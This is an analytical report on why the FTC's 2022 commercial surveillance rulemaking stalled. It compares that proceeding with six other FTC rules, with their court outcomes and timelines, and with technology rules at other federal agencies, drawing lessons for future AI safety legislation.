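In 1973 an appeals court ruled that the FTC could write binding rules under a general clause in its statute. The Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975 then gave the agency explicit power to write rules on unfair or deceptive practices, but required it to hold hearings and allow cross-examination. Few people at the time saw the act as a restriction. Alvaro Bedoya, one of the commissioners who voted for the 2022 notice, pointed out that in the following decade the act was known for substantially increasing the FTC's powers.

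In 1978 the FTC used those powers to consider banning all television advertising aimed at children too young to understand that advertisements are meant to sell them something. It also considered limits on advertising sugary foods to older children. Broadcasters, advertisers and food companies fought the proposals, and a *Washington Post* editorial warned that the FTC would become a "national nanny".

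Congress let the agency's funding lapse briefly in 1980 and then passed the FTC Improvements Act, which added the requirements for advance notice, notices to Congress and economic analysis. The act also barred the FTC from relying on unfairness to finish its children's advertising rule or to issue one in any "substantially similar proceeding". The FTC closed the children's advertising proceeding in 1981. In 1994 Congress added the prevalence requirement and wrote the three-part test for unfairness into the statute.

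Several of the steps that slow the FTC are therefore Congress's response to an earlier rule it thought went too far. The 1980 bar is still law, and it could have caused trouble for the 2022 proceeding because the FTC asked whether to limit personalized advertising to children regardless of parental consent.

After 1980 the FTC used Section 18 to update old rules rather than to start new ones, according to CRS. One explanation is that the new procedural steps made rulemaking too burdensome, as the ossification thesis would predict. Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter, whose later dismissal led to the 2026 Supreme Court ruling on removal, thought the procedure was not as bad as its reputation. She credited Kurt Walters, a former law clerk in her office, with debunking myths about it. As acting chair in 2021, she set up a rulemaking group inside the FTC.

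In July 2021 the FTC removed what it called "self-imposed red tape", meaning steps in its rules of practice that the statute doesn't require. The chair can now preside over the informal hearing or choose who does, and the commissioners can decide earlier which facts are in dispute. It couldn't remove the steps described above, because Congress had imposed them.

### The vote and the 95 questions

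The idea of a privacy rule predated Lina Khan, who became FTC chair in June 2021. Angel's *From Privacy to the Data Economy*, a law review article based on 112 FTC documents, traces much of the thinking behind the 2022 advance notice to Slaughter, who called for a Section 18 rule on data in 2019. In September 2021, nine senators urged the FTC to start one. But a Democratic commissioner left that October, leaving the commission split 2 to 2 by party until Bedoya arrived in May 2022. The FTC voted 3 to 2 for the advance notice on August 11.

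The notice defined commercial surveillance as the collection, aggregation, analysis, retention, transfer or monetization of consumer data. This definition covers almost any business with a customer database, and the FTC counted workers and small businesses as consumers too.

The FTC gave several reasons for going beyond individual cases. The lack of penalties for first violations put careful companies at a disadvantage. An order to improve security does nothing for people whose data a hacker has already stolen, and in 2021 the Supreme Court had taken away the FTC's main way of recovering money for them. Many privacy harms have no obvious dollar value. Its staff was also too small to pursue every company that journalists exposed.

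The 95 questions ranged very widely.

| Subject | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harms to consumers | 1–12 | Which harms have the FTC's own cases failed to address? |
| Children and teenagers | 13–23 | Should teenagers have a way to erase their data? |
| Costs and benefits | 24–29 | What would it cost to issue no rule? |
| Whether to write rules, and data security | 30–36 | Should businesses have to use encryption? |
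| Collection, use and transfer of data | 37–52 | Should companies collect only what a service needs? |
| Automated decisions | 53–64 | Should companies have to certify that their systems are accurate? |
| Discrimination | 65–72 | How common is algorithmic discrimination by race, sex or age? |
| Consent | 73–82 | Which practices should be illegal even if consumers agree to them? |
| Disclosure | 83–93 | Should companies explain how they reach automated decisions? |
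| Remedies and obsolescence | 94–95 | How should a rule allow for changes in business models? |

The questions on automated decisions were the closest the FTC came to a general AI rule. Question 60 raised the possibility of banning or limiting the development of automated systems that produce unfair or deceptive outcomes, either across the economy or in some sectors. Question 94 concerned "algorithmic disgorgement", a remedy that stops a company from profiting from unlawful practices involving its automated systems.

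In question 95, the FTC said it was "alert to the potential obsolescence of any rulemaking" and gave the possible decline of targeted advertising as an example. The risk came sooner than that example suggested, because the comment period ended on November 21, 2022, nine days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Unless the FTC had asked for comments again, a proposal on automated systems drafted a year later would have relied on comments from people who had never used a chatbot like it.

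### The dissents

Commissioners Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson voted no. Both thought Congress should write national privacy rules, and Wilson worried that the notice would become an "excuse to derail" the privacy bill then before the House.

Phillips also argued that the notice failed at its purpose. The statute requires an advance notice to describe the objective and the possible alternatives, and the FTC had listed almost everything as possible. In a footnote, the FTC said it was wary of committing to any approach, even preliminarily, before hearing from the public. Phillips thought such a broad notice would produce a useless record, because if the FTC asks about the costs and benefits of any data practice and any possible rule, nobody can send it comparable numbers. He suggested asking about something definite, such as a limit on exercise apps' use of outside analytics companies.

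Phillips's objection about prevalence was a more serious problem for any eventual rule. The FTC had punished companies for lying about targeted advertising, but it had never brought a case alleging that targeted advertising is itself unfair, and it had never found facial recognition or automated decision-making unfair in themselves. To suggest that harmful practices were widespread, the notice cited cases as different as a "revenge porn" website and a tenant-screening company. Phillips saw question 60 as a sign that the majority might "put the kibosh on the development of artificial intelligence".

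The majority answered some of these objections. Bedoya said breadth was appropriate at the most preliminary step, when the FTC was "just asking questions". Slaughter argued that the statute limited the project, since the FTC could ban only practices that were both prevalent and unfair or deceptive. When critics said the subject was too big for an agency, she replied that the FTC's franchise rule already covered a sector with more than 8 million workers.

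Slaughter's reply about size would have had to persuade judges as well as her colleagues. Six weeks before the vote, the Supreme Court had applied the major questions doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA*. Under that doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide a matter of vast significance. CRS wrote that challengers would likely invoke it against any final surveillance rule.

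On the practical question, later events favor Phillips. He had supported three narrower advance notices, on impersonating businesses or government, false promises of earnings, and telemarketing. By January 2025, all three had led to at least a proposed rule, but the commercial surveillance notice, which he opposed, had not.

### Comments, and then silence

The FTC held a five-and-a-half-hour online forum on September 8, 2022, where members of the public could speak for two minutes each. According to Mondaq's *Federal Trade Commission Moves Forward on Privacy Rulemaking*, an FTC staff member gave a presentation that picked out three of the 95 questions as key: which practices are prevalent, how to measure the harm, and which harms enforcement had missed. All three bear directly on what Section 18 would require the FTC to prove, so the staff evidently knew where a rule was most likely to fail.

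The FTC received more than 11,000 comments, according to Foley Hoag's *Thirty-Three State Attorneys General Show Support for FTC's Proposed Crackdown*. A smaller set, from companies, advocacy groups, researchers and other organizations, needed real analysis. Future of Privacy Forum's *Record Set*, a study of the responses, puts that set at more than 1,200. Industry groups argued that the FTC lacked the authority and should pursue hackers rather than the businesses they attack.

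By April 2023 the FTC had not decided whether to propose a rule or what it would contain, according to the news service MLex (Swift, 2023). Its position had hardly changed twenty months later. The surveillance rule's entry in the FTC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities (2024)* ends with the sentence "Staff is reviewing the public comments." The same document gave a target season for the next step on the rules covering hidden fees and earnings claims, but no target date for the surveillance rule.

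### The privacy bills in Congress

While the FTC was collecting comments, Congress was considering bills that would have made the rule unnecessary. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act on July 20, 2022, three weeks before the FTC's vote. The bill would have limited the data companies collect and put the FTC in charge of enforcing a national framework. It had bipartisan support, and Bedoya called it the strongest privacy bill ever to come so close to passing.

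The bill's supporters on the Commission said they would defer to it if it passed. Bedoya promised not to vote for any rule that overlapped with it, and Khan said that a strong federal law would lead the FTC to reassess whether the proceeding was worth continuing. Slaughter wanted to carry on in the meantime, reasoning that the record would help whoever eventually wrote the rules. She thought the worst outcome would be for the FTC never to start and Congress never to pass a law.

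The House never voted on the bill, partly because California's leaders objected that it would override their stronger state law, and it expired with that Congress in January 2023. In April 2024 the chairs of the House and Senate commerce committees released a successor, the American Privacy Rights Act. The draft would have terminated the FTC's surveillance proceeding by name on the day it became law. House leaders objected, the House committee canceled a vote on the bill in June 2024, and it also expired.

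The FTC did start, so Slaughter's worst outcome didn't quite happen. But Congress passed no law, and the FTC wrote no rule.

### What happened after January 2025

On January 17, 2025, Khan's FTC published a separate request for information about "surveillance pricing", the use of personal data to set individual prices. Andrew Ferguson became chair on January 20 and ended the comment period within days. Retail Brew's *New FTC chair shuts down public comment on retailers’ surveillance pricing* (2025) reports that the comment period had been open for less than a week. The older surveillance proceeding had no open comment period, and Ferguson could leave it alone.

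The Federal Trade Commission's September 2025 agenda listed 14 rulemakings, still including the "potential" surveillance rule. The FTC's *Regulatory Agenda* of August 2026 lists 11, and the surveillance rule isn't one of them. Its absence is weaker evidence that the FTC has abandoned the rule than it looks, because the agenda covers only rulemakings likely to affect small businesses. The rules on franchises and funeral homes have also disappeared from the list, although both are still in force, probably because the FTC isn't currently revising them. The surveillance rule was never adopted, so its absence probably means that nobody is working on it.

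The FTC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities (2026)* (2026), which blames the previous administration for "overactive rulemaking", mentions the commercial surveillance rulemaking only in a footnote. The footnote lists the FTC rules that people named when the White House asked the public in 2025 which federal regulations should be removed. The list includes the "Commercial Surveillance and Data Security Rule", which the FTC never proposed.

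Neither document reports a withdrawal, so the rule counts as stalled. Angel describes the proceeding as apparently "defunct", but the FTC took no vote to end it. By contrast, *FTC rescinds policy requiring health apps to notify customers after a breach* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the commissioners voted unanimously in September 2026 to rescind a 2021 policy statement on data breaches at health apps.

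Ferguson's FTC did return to one piece of the subject in 2026, when it proposed that companies disclose when they use personal data to set prices. MediaPost's *NetChoice To FTC* (2026) reports that NetChoice, a technology industry group, asked the agency to drop the idea for lack of evidence of "a widespread problem". This resembles the prevalence objection of 2022, though NetChoice's complaint about "enforcement policy" suggests that the FTC was planning a policy statement rather than a Section 18 rule. Palomarez (2026), in *Trump FTC Disappoints with Khan-tinued Biz Reg*, complained from the business side that Ferguson was following Khan. A rule on AI is less likely. Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids’ Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking* (2026) reports that the FTC's consumer protection director said in January 2026 that there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" among its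 planned rules.

### Which cause mattered most

One stalled rule is not enough to determine why it stalled, because all the suspected causes were present at once. It is also a poor guide to how often rules stall, since people study it because it failed. This case can still disprove a strong claim, such as the claim that an agency with a willing majority and plenty of public interest will at least produce a proposal. Comparing it with the other rulemakings that Khan's FTC ran in the same years can help a little in explaining the stall.

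The Section 18 procedure can't be the whole explanation, because the FTC's rules on impersonation and hidden fees each went through it in 26 months, counting from the advance notice to publication of the final rule. But those rules were easier. Only 17 people took part in the hearing on fees, and the impersonation rule rested on some 20 years of cases against the same kind of fraud. The procedure is more burdensome for broader rules. In a rule on data practices, the FTC would have had to define each practice, show that it was prevalent and justify calling it unfair, and a hearing could have raised disputed facts about every one of them.

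The notice's breadth therefore looks like a better explanation. Four days after the vote, Hutnik, VanDruff and Burstein (2022) wrote in *The FTC's Privacy Rulemaking* that so broad a notice was unlikely to lead to a rule anytime soon. Because they made this prediction in advance, it deserves more weight than an explanation made afterwards.

But after asking 95 questions, the FTC could have proposed a rule on just one of them. Data security was the obvious candidate. The agency had many orders against companies that failed to protect customers' information, and Phillips had complained that the notice neglected this work. Nothing in the public record explains why the FTC didn't do this. The commissioners may have wanted a broad rule or none, or the staff may have had no time.

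Lack of time is a plausible explanation. The FTC's 2024 plan describes more than a dozen rulemakings and rule reviews in progress, several of which had been waiting for years. The number of comments alone wasn't the obstacle, since the rule on non-compete clauses drew more than twice as many and the FTC finished it about a year after the comment period closed. That rule, however, was a competition measure and didn't have to go through Section 18. Khan's FTC evidently put other rules first, and it dealt with some of the 2022 subjects elsewhere, for example by proposing changes to its rule on children's online privacy in January 2024.

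The bills in Congress probably mattered less. While they were pending, they gave the FTC a reason to hold back, since either one could have made years of staff work pointless. But no such bill was advancing between January 2023 and April 2024, and the FTC proposed nothing then either. Fear of the courts may have been a stronger reason for caution, but there is no way to tell, because it would leave no trace in the record.

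The change of administration ended the proceeding, but it doesn't explain why the FTC hadn't finished a rule in the previous 29 months. Its main effect was to set a foreseeable deadline, which fell before January 2025. Under the Congressional Review Act, the new Congress could use a fast-track procedure to overturn rules that agencies had finished after roughly mid-August 2024, about 24 months after the FTC's advance notice. At the 26-month pace of the fees rule, the surveillance rule would have come out in October 2024, too late to be safe from that procedure. At the pace of the EPA's toxic air rules, about five and a half years, it would have come out in early 2028.

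Khan might have met the deadline by starting a narrow rule in the summer of 2021. By the time Bedoya restored the majority in May 2022, a rule could meet it only by moving as fast as the quickest ones and facing no serious obstacle. The commissioners' staggered seven-year terms used to give an unfinished rule some protection, because its supporters could stay on under the next President, even if only as a minority. President Trump dismissed Slaughter and Bedoya in March 2025, and since the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling any President can do the same.

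An AI safety rule at another agency would not be subject to the prevalence test or the cross-examination, which apply only to the FTC. But unless a statute compels the next leadership to continue, the agency head would still have only perhaps three years to finish the rule, and a notice as broad as the FTC's would use up much of that time before anyone had drafted a rule.

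## FTC rules that were finished, and which of them survived

While the surveillance proceeding stalled, the FTC finished several other rules. Six of them are useful to compare because the agency published them all within sixteen months and wrote nearly all of them under one chair. Courts struck down the click-to-cancel rule on subscriptions, a rule on car dealers, and a ban on most non-compete clauses. The rules on hidden fees, impersonation, and children's privacy survived. The three rejected rules had different faults, two of which the FTC could have avoided by taking one more step in each case.

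### Click-to-cancel and the missing analysis

A "negative option" is a contract term that lets a seller treat a customer's silence as consent to further charges. The FTC first regulated the practice in 1973, but only for arrangements like book-of-the-month clubs, not for automatic renewals or free trials that turn into paid subscriptions. In October 2019 the FTC published an advance notice asking whether to update the rule, and received only 17 comments. In April 2023 it proposed new text covering every kind of negative option in every medium, and in October 2024 it adopted a final version by a vote of 3 to 2. The final version would have required sellers to describe their offers truthfully, disclose the important terms, get separate consent to the recurring charge, and make canceling at least as easy as signing up.

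When the FTC amends an existing rule, its statute requires a preliminary economic analysis only if the amendment would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. The FTC estimated in 2023 that this amendment's effect would be below that threshold because most sellers already had disclosures and cancellation methods, so it published no analysis. Industry groups disputed the estimate at the informal hearing that Section 18 guarantees.

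In April 2024 the administrative law judge who ran the hearing found that the rule would pass the $100 million threshold. The FTC believed that 106,000 businesses used negative options, so the total would stay under the threshold only if they spent less than about $940 each on average. The judge calculated that, even at the lowest rates, this meant fewer than 23 hours of work per business by lawyers, web developers and other professionals. The cable industry's trade association estimated that a single major operator would spend between $12 million and $25 million.

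The judge also noticed a contradiction in the FTC's position. The rule would be cheap only if nearly all sellers already complied, but the FTC could write it only if the bad practices were prevalent. If each seller that had to change its website and checkout spent $5,000, the total would reach $100 million with 20,000 such sellers, about a fifth of the 106,000. An agency that proves a problem is common across a large market will often also prove that fixing it is expensive.

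After the judge's finding, the FTC still prepared no preliminary analysis and issued the final rule with only a final analysis. An alarm company, Michigan's newspaper publishers, online advertisers, the US Chamber of Commerce and others sued in four appeals courts, and a random draw sent the cases to the Eighth Circuit. The court refused to suspend the rule while it considered the case. On July 8, 2025, six days before companies had to comply, three judges vacated the whole rule without dissent.

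The Eighth Circuit's decision in *Custom Communications, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* rests on the statutory words "shall issue". The FTC argued that nothing in the statute required a preliminary analysis so late in the process. The court answered that the agency could have republished the proposal with the analysis, as it had republished proposals in earlier rulemakings. The court also noted that the final analysis must respond to comments on the preliminary one, which is impossible if the public never sees one.

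The FTC then argued that the omission was harmless. Companies had submitted expert reports at the hearing, and the FTC's lowest estimate of the benefits was seven times its highest estimate of the costs. But the hearing had covered the costs of the proposed rule, not the costs and benefits of alternatives. The judges thought comments on alternatives might have changed the result, especially given the 3 to 2 vote. They also worried that excusing the FTC would encourage it to start future rules with an unrealistically low estimate.

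The statute bars courts from reviewing the quality of such an analysis, and they may set a rule aside on this ground only if the FTC "failed entirely" to prepare one. Even a thin analysis would probably have been enough to defeat this objection. The companies had also argued that the rule was too general for Section 18, which requires the FTC to define unfair practices "with specificity", and that the FTC had not shown those practices to be prevalent across the economy. The court did not rule on those arguments.

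Timing is a likely reason for the omission. The FTC had six months between the judge's finding and the final vote. Republishing the proposal would have meant another round of comments, perhaps another hearing, and a serious risk of running past the inauguration in January 2025. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, who voted no, accused the majority of a "race to cross the finish line". There is no other explanation in the opinion for the decision not to republish. If Holyoak was right, the approaching change of administration contributed to the procedural fault, although no politician struck down the rule.

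Andrew Ferguson, who had also voted against the rule, was chair by March 2025. That month, the agency's lawyers still defended every part of it in the *Brief of the Federal Trade Commission* (2025), citing tens of thousands of consumer complaints a year. In May the FTC delayed the compliance date by two months but did not try to repeal the rule. This case separates legal from political failure about as clearly as any in the record.

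The FTC did have its own reason to fight. Much of the brief is an argument that Section 18 allows rules covering many industries at once, a power that a chair of either party might want to keep. But the leadership could still have given up, as it soon did with the non-compete ban.

### The car-dealer rule and the missing notice

In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act let the FTC write rules for car dealers through ordinary notice and comment, which is easier than the Section 18 procedure. The FTC held three public roundtables, then relied for a decade on individual cases and advice to businesses. In July 2022 it concluded that dealers' abuses had persisted and proposed a rule, without first issuing an advance notice.

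The FTC received more than 27,000 comments on its rule for car dealers and published the final version on January 4, 2024. The rule banned sixteen kinds of misrepresentation and required dealers to state a car's true price in their first reply to a customer. It also banned charges for worthless add-ons, such as a service that duplicates the car's warranty. Two dealers' associations sued the same day, and the FTC suspended the rule until the case was over.

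The Fifth Circuit vacated the FTC's rule on car dealers on January 27, 2025, by 2 votes to 1, because the agency had not published an advance notice. The statute excused the FTC from publishing one, but the agency's own procedural regulations required it before "any trade regulation rule proceeding", meaning any rule made under the FTC's power to define unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC argued that its power over car dealers came from Dodd-Frank, to which a different set of its regulations applied.

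Judge Higginbotham (2025), in *National Automobile Dealers Association v. Federal Trade Commission*, rejected that reading. He reasoned that Dodd-Frank had relaxed the procedure but created no new power, so the rule still came under the FTC's older power. Congress had also only "authorized" the FTC to use the shorter procedure and had not ordered it to. The FTC could have rewritten its regulations to use the exemption, but they remained binding until it did.

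An exemption for car dealers would have fit naturally among the FTC's July 2021 changes to its rules of practice, which it made a year before it proposed the rule.

The judges disagreed most sharply about whether the lack of an advance notice had harmed the dealers. The majority vacated the rule because it was not clear that a notice would have made no difference. The FTC had changed parts of the rule in response to comments, which suggested to the majority that earlier comments might have changed more. Judge Stephen Higginson, dissenting, pointed to a decade of roundtables and complaints in which the same associations had taken part. They had sent the FTC hundreds of pages and could not name anything they had been prevented from saying. His argument is more persuasive on the facts, since a brief advance notice would have told the dealers very little they didn't already know. But under the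 majority's test, an agency that skips a required step will find it very hard to prove that the step would have been useless.

### The non-compete ban and the missing authority

The FTC based its non-compete ban on Section 6(g) of the FTC Act, which lets it "make rules and regulations" to carry out the act. An appeals court had accepted Section 6(g) as a source of binding rules in 1973, and it requires no advance notice, finding of prevalence or hearing. The FTC avoided Section 18, which covers unfair or deceptive practices, by classing non-compete clauses as an unfair method of competition. Section 5 bans those methods separately.

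The FTC estimated that about 30 million people, one worker in five, were bound by a non-compete clause. Its rule would have banned nearly all new ones and canceled most existing ones, except those binding executives in policy-making jobs who earned at least $151,164. Ryan, a Texas company, sued on April 23, 2024, the day the FTC adopted the rule. On August 20, fifteen days before the rule was due to take effect, a federal judge in Dallas set it aside nationwide.

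In *Ryan LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas called Section 6(g) of the FTC Act a "housekeeping statute", which lets the agency organize its own work but not bind the public. The clause is seventh in a list of twelve powers, almost all of them investigative. Congress set no penalty for breaking a rule made under it, though it usually set one when it meant an agency's rules to have the force of law. Until 1962 the FTC said it had no power to make binding rules, and it made none under Section 6(g) between 1978 and its ban on non-compete agreements.

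The FTC's best argument came from what Congress did after the 1973 ruling. In 1975 Congress moved rules on unfair or deceptive practices into Section 18, but added that this would not affect "any authority" the FTC had to make rules about competition. In 1980 it amended the act again and left Section 6(g) alone. The FTC took both actions as approval. The court answered that preserving whatever authority the FTC had did not give it any new authority.

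The court also found the rule arbitrary. The FTC's studies compared states that enforced non-competes to different degrees, but no state had restricted them as much as the FTC proposed to. The court held that the agency had not adequately explained why it chose a near-total ban over a rule aimed at the most harmful clauses.

The FTC appealed, and in March 2025, under Ferguson, it asked for a pause. On September 5, 2025, the commissioners voted 3 to 1 to drop that appeal and another from Florida, where a judge had blocked enforcement against a single plaintiff. A court had struck down the rule, and the new leadership gave up the chance to have it restored. No appeals court reviewed the Dallas judgment, which still conflicts with the 1973 appeals court ruling that accepted Section 6(g) as a source of binding rules.

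### What the FTC could have repaired

In all three cases the FTC skipped steps that it believed the law allowed it to skip. It omitted one analysis for the subscription rule, one notice for the car-dealer rule, and all of Section 18 for the non-compete ban. The first two faults are easy to fix in principle. The law firm Covington (2025) noted after the Eighth Circuit's ruling on the subscription rule that the FTC could at least publish the missing analysis and take comments on it, though this would burden an agency short of resources. To revive the car-dealer rule, the FTC needed to issue an advance notice and a new proposal. Only the non-compete ban needed a higher court or a new statute to revive it.

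The FTC did not quickly fix either of the first two rules. In February 2026 it formally removed all three from its regulations. The White House budget office counted the removals as deregulatory actions under the order that requires agencies to cut old rules in exchange for new ones, even though courts had already stopped all three. The FTC's August 2026 agenda lists only the withdrawal of the car dealer rule.

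Parts of the click-to-cancel rule survived outside the FTC. Covington pointed out that a 2010 federal statute on online subscriptions still applies, with civil penalties, and that several states had copied ideas from the FTC's proposal into their own laws. New York City has gone further and now requires subscriptions to be as easy to cancel as to start (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*). A business that sells nationally still has to follow these laws, which differ from place to place.

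### The rules that survived

The FTC's rule on hidden fees completed the whole Section 18 procedure, but with a much narrower scope than first proposed. The November 2023 proposal applied to goods and services in general. It would have stopped businesses from leaving mandatory fees out of advertised prices and from misrepresenting what a fee was for. The final rule kept both requirements but applied them only to live-event tickets and short-term lodging.

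The smaller scope must have removed many possible plaintiffs, since a landlord or a restaurant had no reason to sue over a rule about concert tickets. Click-to-cancel covered any seller with a recurring charge, and the businesses that joined or supported the lawsuit against it ranged from alarm installers to spa franchises. The smaller scope also meant that the FTC no longer had to show that hidden fees were common in every trade. But the car-dealer rule failed even though it covered a single trade, so a small scope doesn't guarantee that a rule will survive.

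Companies may also disobey a rule that survives. Palomarez, who heads a business lobby, wrote in October 2026 that hotels in Washington, D.C. were still advertising one price and adding mandatory fees later. He gave no count, and he had a motive to stress the point because he was arguing that the FTC should pursue those hotels instead of writing new policy.

The impersonation rule, published in March 2024, prohibits posing as a government agency or a business. Its survival is unsurprising, because few legitimate companies would spend money defending impersonation.

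The FTC made its children's privacy amendments under a different law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, which directs it to write rules on the collection of children's data and lets it use ordinary notice and comment. The agency therefore did not have to find that a practice was prevalent or hold a hearing with cross-examination. It proposed the changes in January 2024, approved them a year later, and published them in April 2025 under new leadership. Among other things, the amendments require a parent's separate consent before a company passes a child's data to outside advertisers.

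The 2022 surveillance notice also covered children's data, and the FTC finished a rule on that subject within three years. The notice's other subjects never reached a proposal. For children's data, Congress had already given the FTC a specific grant of power and a normal rulemaking procedure, so the agency did not have to build a theory of unfairness first. This is the most encouraging of the six cases for anyone drafting an AI safety statute, because the FTC finished the rule even though the subject was technical and the affected companies were large.

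### How long each rule took

Most of the dates come from the FTC's agendas and the court opinions. Each interval below is the time between two Federal Register publication dates, rounded to the nearest month.

| Rule | Advance notice | Months to proposal | Months from proposal to final rule | Final rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click-to-cancel | October 2019 | 43 | 19 | November 2024 | Vacated |
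| Car dealers | None | – | 18 | January 2024 | Vacated |
| Non-competes | None | – | 16 | May 2024 | Struck down; appeal dropped |
| Hidden fees | November 2022 | 12 | 14 | January 2025 | In force |
| Impersonation | December 2021 | 10 | 16 | March 2024 | In force |
| Children's privacy | None | – | 15 | April 2025 | In force |
| Commercial surveillance | August 2022 | No proposal | – | – | Stalled |

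After publishing a proposal, the FTC took 14, 16 and 19 months to finish the three rules that went through Section 18, and 15, 16 and 18 months to finish the three that avoided it. Section 18's hearings and extra findings therefore did not noticeably lengthen this stage. Large statistical studies likewise found that most rules were final within two years of being proposed.

The rules differ in how long the FTC took before the proposal, which was between 10 and 43 months for the Section 18 rules. The rules without an advance notice also had long early histories, which the table leaves out. The FTC began its review of the children's privacy rule in 2019, began studying non-competes in 2018, and held its first roundtables on car dealers in 2011. Skipping the advance notice shortened the documented process, but that doesn't show that the FTC got from first idea to final rule any faster.

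The sample includes only finished rules, so these six can't show that every proposal leads to a final rule. The rule on false promises of earnings is a counterexample. The FTC had proposed it by January 2025, and the agency's August 2026 agenda, at least 19 months later, still lists it as proposed. The FTC's leadership changed almost immediately after it published the proposal.

The fees rule is the closest match for the surveillance proceeding. The FTC published the surveillance notice on August 22, 2022, and the fees notice eleven weeks later, on November 8. Both proceedings had the same chair, statutory procedure and political deadline. Comments on fees closed in February 2023, and the FTC published a proposed rule nine months later. Comments on surveillance closed in November 2022, and the FTC published no proposal in the 26 months before the inauguration.

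At the speeds in the table, the FTC would have had to propose its surveillance rule between about June and November 2023 to finish by January 2025. That was feasible for a rule on one practice, but much harder for a rule on the whole subject, with 95 questions and more than 11,000 comments.

The fees rule also shows that a rule can start broad and still be finished. The FTC proposed it for the whole economy and narrowed it at the end. An agency can usually do this because opponents who commented on the broad rule have already had a chance to address the narrower one it contains. But the agency must first publish the text of a proposed rule, and the fees proposal dealt with a single practice across many industries, while the surveillance notice covered dozens of practices across many industries.

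Finishing late was less risky for the FTC's rules than it looked. Click-to-cancel and the fees rule both came out after the August 2024 cutoff, so the new Congress could have used its fast-track procedure to overturn them, but it overturned neither. Click-to-cancel was already in court, which may have made overturning it less urgent, but the fees rule has lasted without that protection. Congress could have used the same procedure against a surveillance rule finished in late 2024, but that rule might have survived too.

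### The FTC's new proposals in 2026

The FTC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) says the agency's role is to be "a cop on the beat for our markets ...", but it also announces two new rulemakings, on negative options and rental housing fees. The FTC sent draft advance notices for both to the White House on January 30, 2026. Any final rules will count as significant, so they will need another White House review.

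More than six years after the first advance notice on negative options, Ferguson's FTC went back to the beginning of the procedure. Ferguson had voted against the earlier rule. The agency already had most of the evidence, and the Eighth Circuit had told it what analysis was missing. Publishing that analysis would have been faster, but starting again lets the new majority write a different rule. The August 2026 agenda's entry on negative options covers only the removal of the vacated text.

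The rental notice appeared in the Federal Register on March 13, six weeks after the FTC sent the draft for review. The FTC's *Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees in Online Food Delivery Services* (2026), also an advance notice, followed a month later. The general fees proposal of 2023 would have covered both industries, but the FTC left them out of the final rule. Ferguson's FTC is therefore reopening Khan's subject one industry at a time. If each new rule takes 26 months, as the first fees rule did, the rental rule would be final in May 2028 and the food delivery rule in June. That would leave about seven or eight months before the next inauguration, and considerably less before the date after which a hostile Congress in 2029 could overturn any newly finished rule.

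The impersonation rule is also on the August 2026 list of current rulemakings, although the agenda doesn't describe any change to it.

In August 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to propose a policy statement on personalized pricing rather than write a rule. Under it, a business that sets prices using personal data should say so whenever customers would not expect it, and should disclose the basis for the price and the types of data used. According to Baker McKenzie's *FTC proposes enforcement framework for personalized pricing* (2026), the FTC considers failure to disclose "likely" to violate Section 5 and intends to direct its enforcement accordingly. PBS's *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing* reports one of the FTC's examples, in which a seller identifies a customer as a new parent and puts the more expensive baby thermometers at the top of the search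 results. Ferguson conceded that the FTC has no power to ban the practice in all circumstances.

The FTC can issue a policy statement without the steps that took up its time on other rules. It doesn't have to prove that hidden personalized pricing is prevalent, and Palomarez complained that it had offered hypothetical cases instead of evidence. He recalled that Ferguson, as a commissioner in January 2025, had made the same criticism of Khan's early findings. That objection could have decided a court challenge to a Section 18 rule, but it carries much less force against a statement of enforcement plans, because the FTC would still have to prove its case against each company.

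A policy statement is quicker to issue than a rule but gives the FTC less power. The law firm Alston & Bird points out that the pricing statement would not have the weight of a rule, so the FTC could not base a claim for money on it. A later majority could also withdraw it with a single vote, as Ferguson's FTC decided to do with a 2023 policy statement on face recognition and other biometric data. Comments on the pricing statement closed on September 18, 2026, and in mid-October Palomarez was still describing it as a draft.

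## Technology rules at other agencies, with and without a deadline from Congress

The FTC could be a special case because its procedure is slower and its main statute is worded generally. Most agencies that regulate technology use ordinary notice and comment, and Congress has ordered some of them to finish a rule by a set date. If those agencies did much better, that would suggest giving AI safety rules to a different agency and setting a deadline.

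Four rules help to test this, but they can't show how often technology rules fail, because rules that run into trouble attract more attention.

| Rule | Agency | Order from Congress | Proposed | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-to-car radio | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | None | January 2017 | Withdrawn in November 2023 |
| Data brokers | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | None | December 2024 | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
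| Drones beyond the operator's sight | Federal Aviation Administration | 2024 Act; final rule due December 7, 2026 | August 2025 | Late; final draft at the White House |
| Cyber incident reporting | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | 2022 Act; final rule due October 2025 | April 2024 | Late; final draft at the White House |

### Car-to-car radio

In January 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed requiring every new car and light truck to carry a radio that would broadcast its speed, heading and braking to nearby vehicles. Each vehicle's computer would warn its driver of a likely crash. Radio works around corners and in bad weather, where cameras can fail. No statute required NHTSA to write the rule.

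The technical requirements were all written for one kind of short-range radio, DSRC. Carmakers could choose another kind only if it could exchange messages with DSRC. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) controlled the band of spectrum that DSRC used and was already considering whether to open it to other devices, such as cordless telephones. NHTSA asked commenters what that would mean for the rule. About twenty automotive organizations replied and generally agreed that NHTSA would have to revisit the mandate if the FCC changed the rules for the band.

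Industry opposition did not stop the rule. NHTSA received 492 comments, and most of the organizations that wrote in supported a mandate. Most of the objections came from individuals worried about privacy, hacking or sensitivity to electromagnetic fields.

In November 2020 the FCC gave 45 of the band's 75 megahertz to unlicensed devices. It also required users of 20 of the remaining 30 megahertz to switch from DSRC to a newer radio technology derived from cellular networks. NHTSA would have had to redo its analysis for a different radio technology using less than half the spectrum. Three years later NHTSA withdrew the proposal, writing in the Federal Register (2023) that a revision "cannot be reasonably accomplished at this time", although it still saw "tremendous promise" in the technology.

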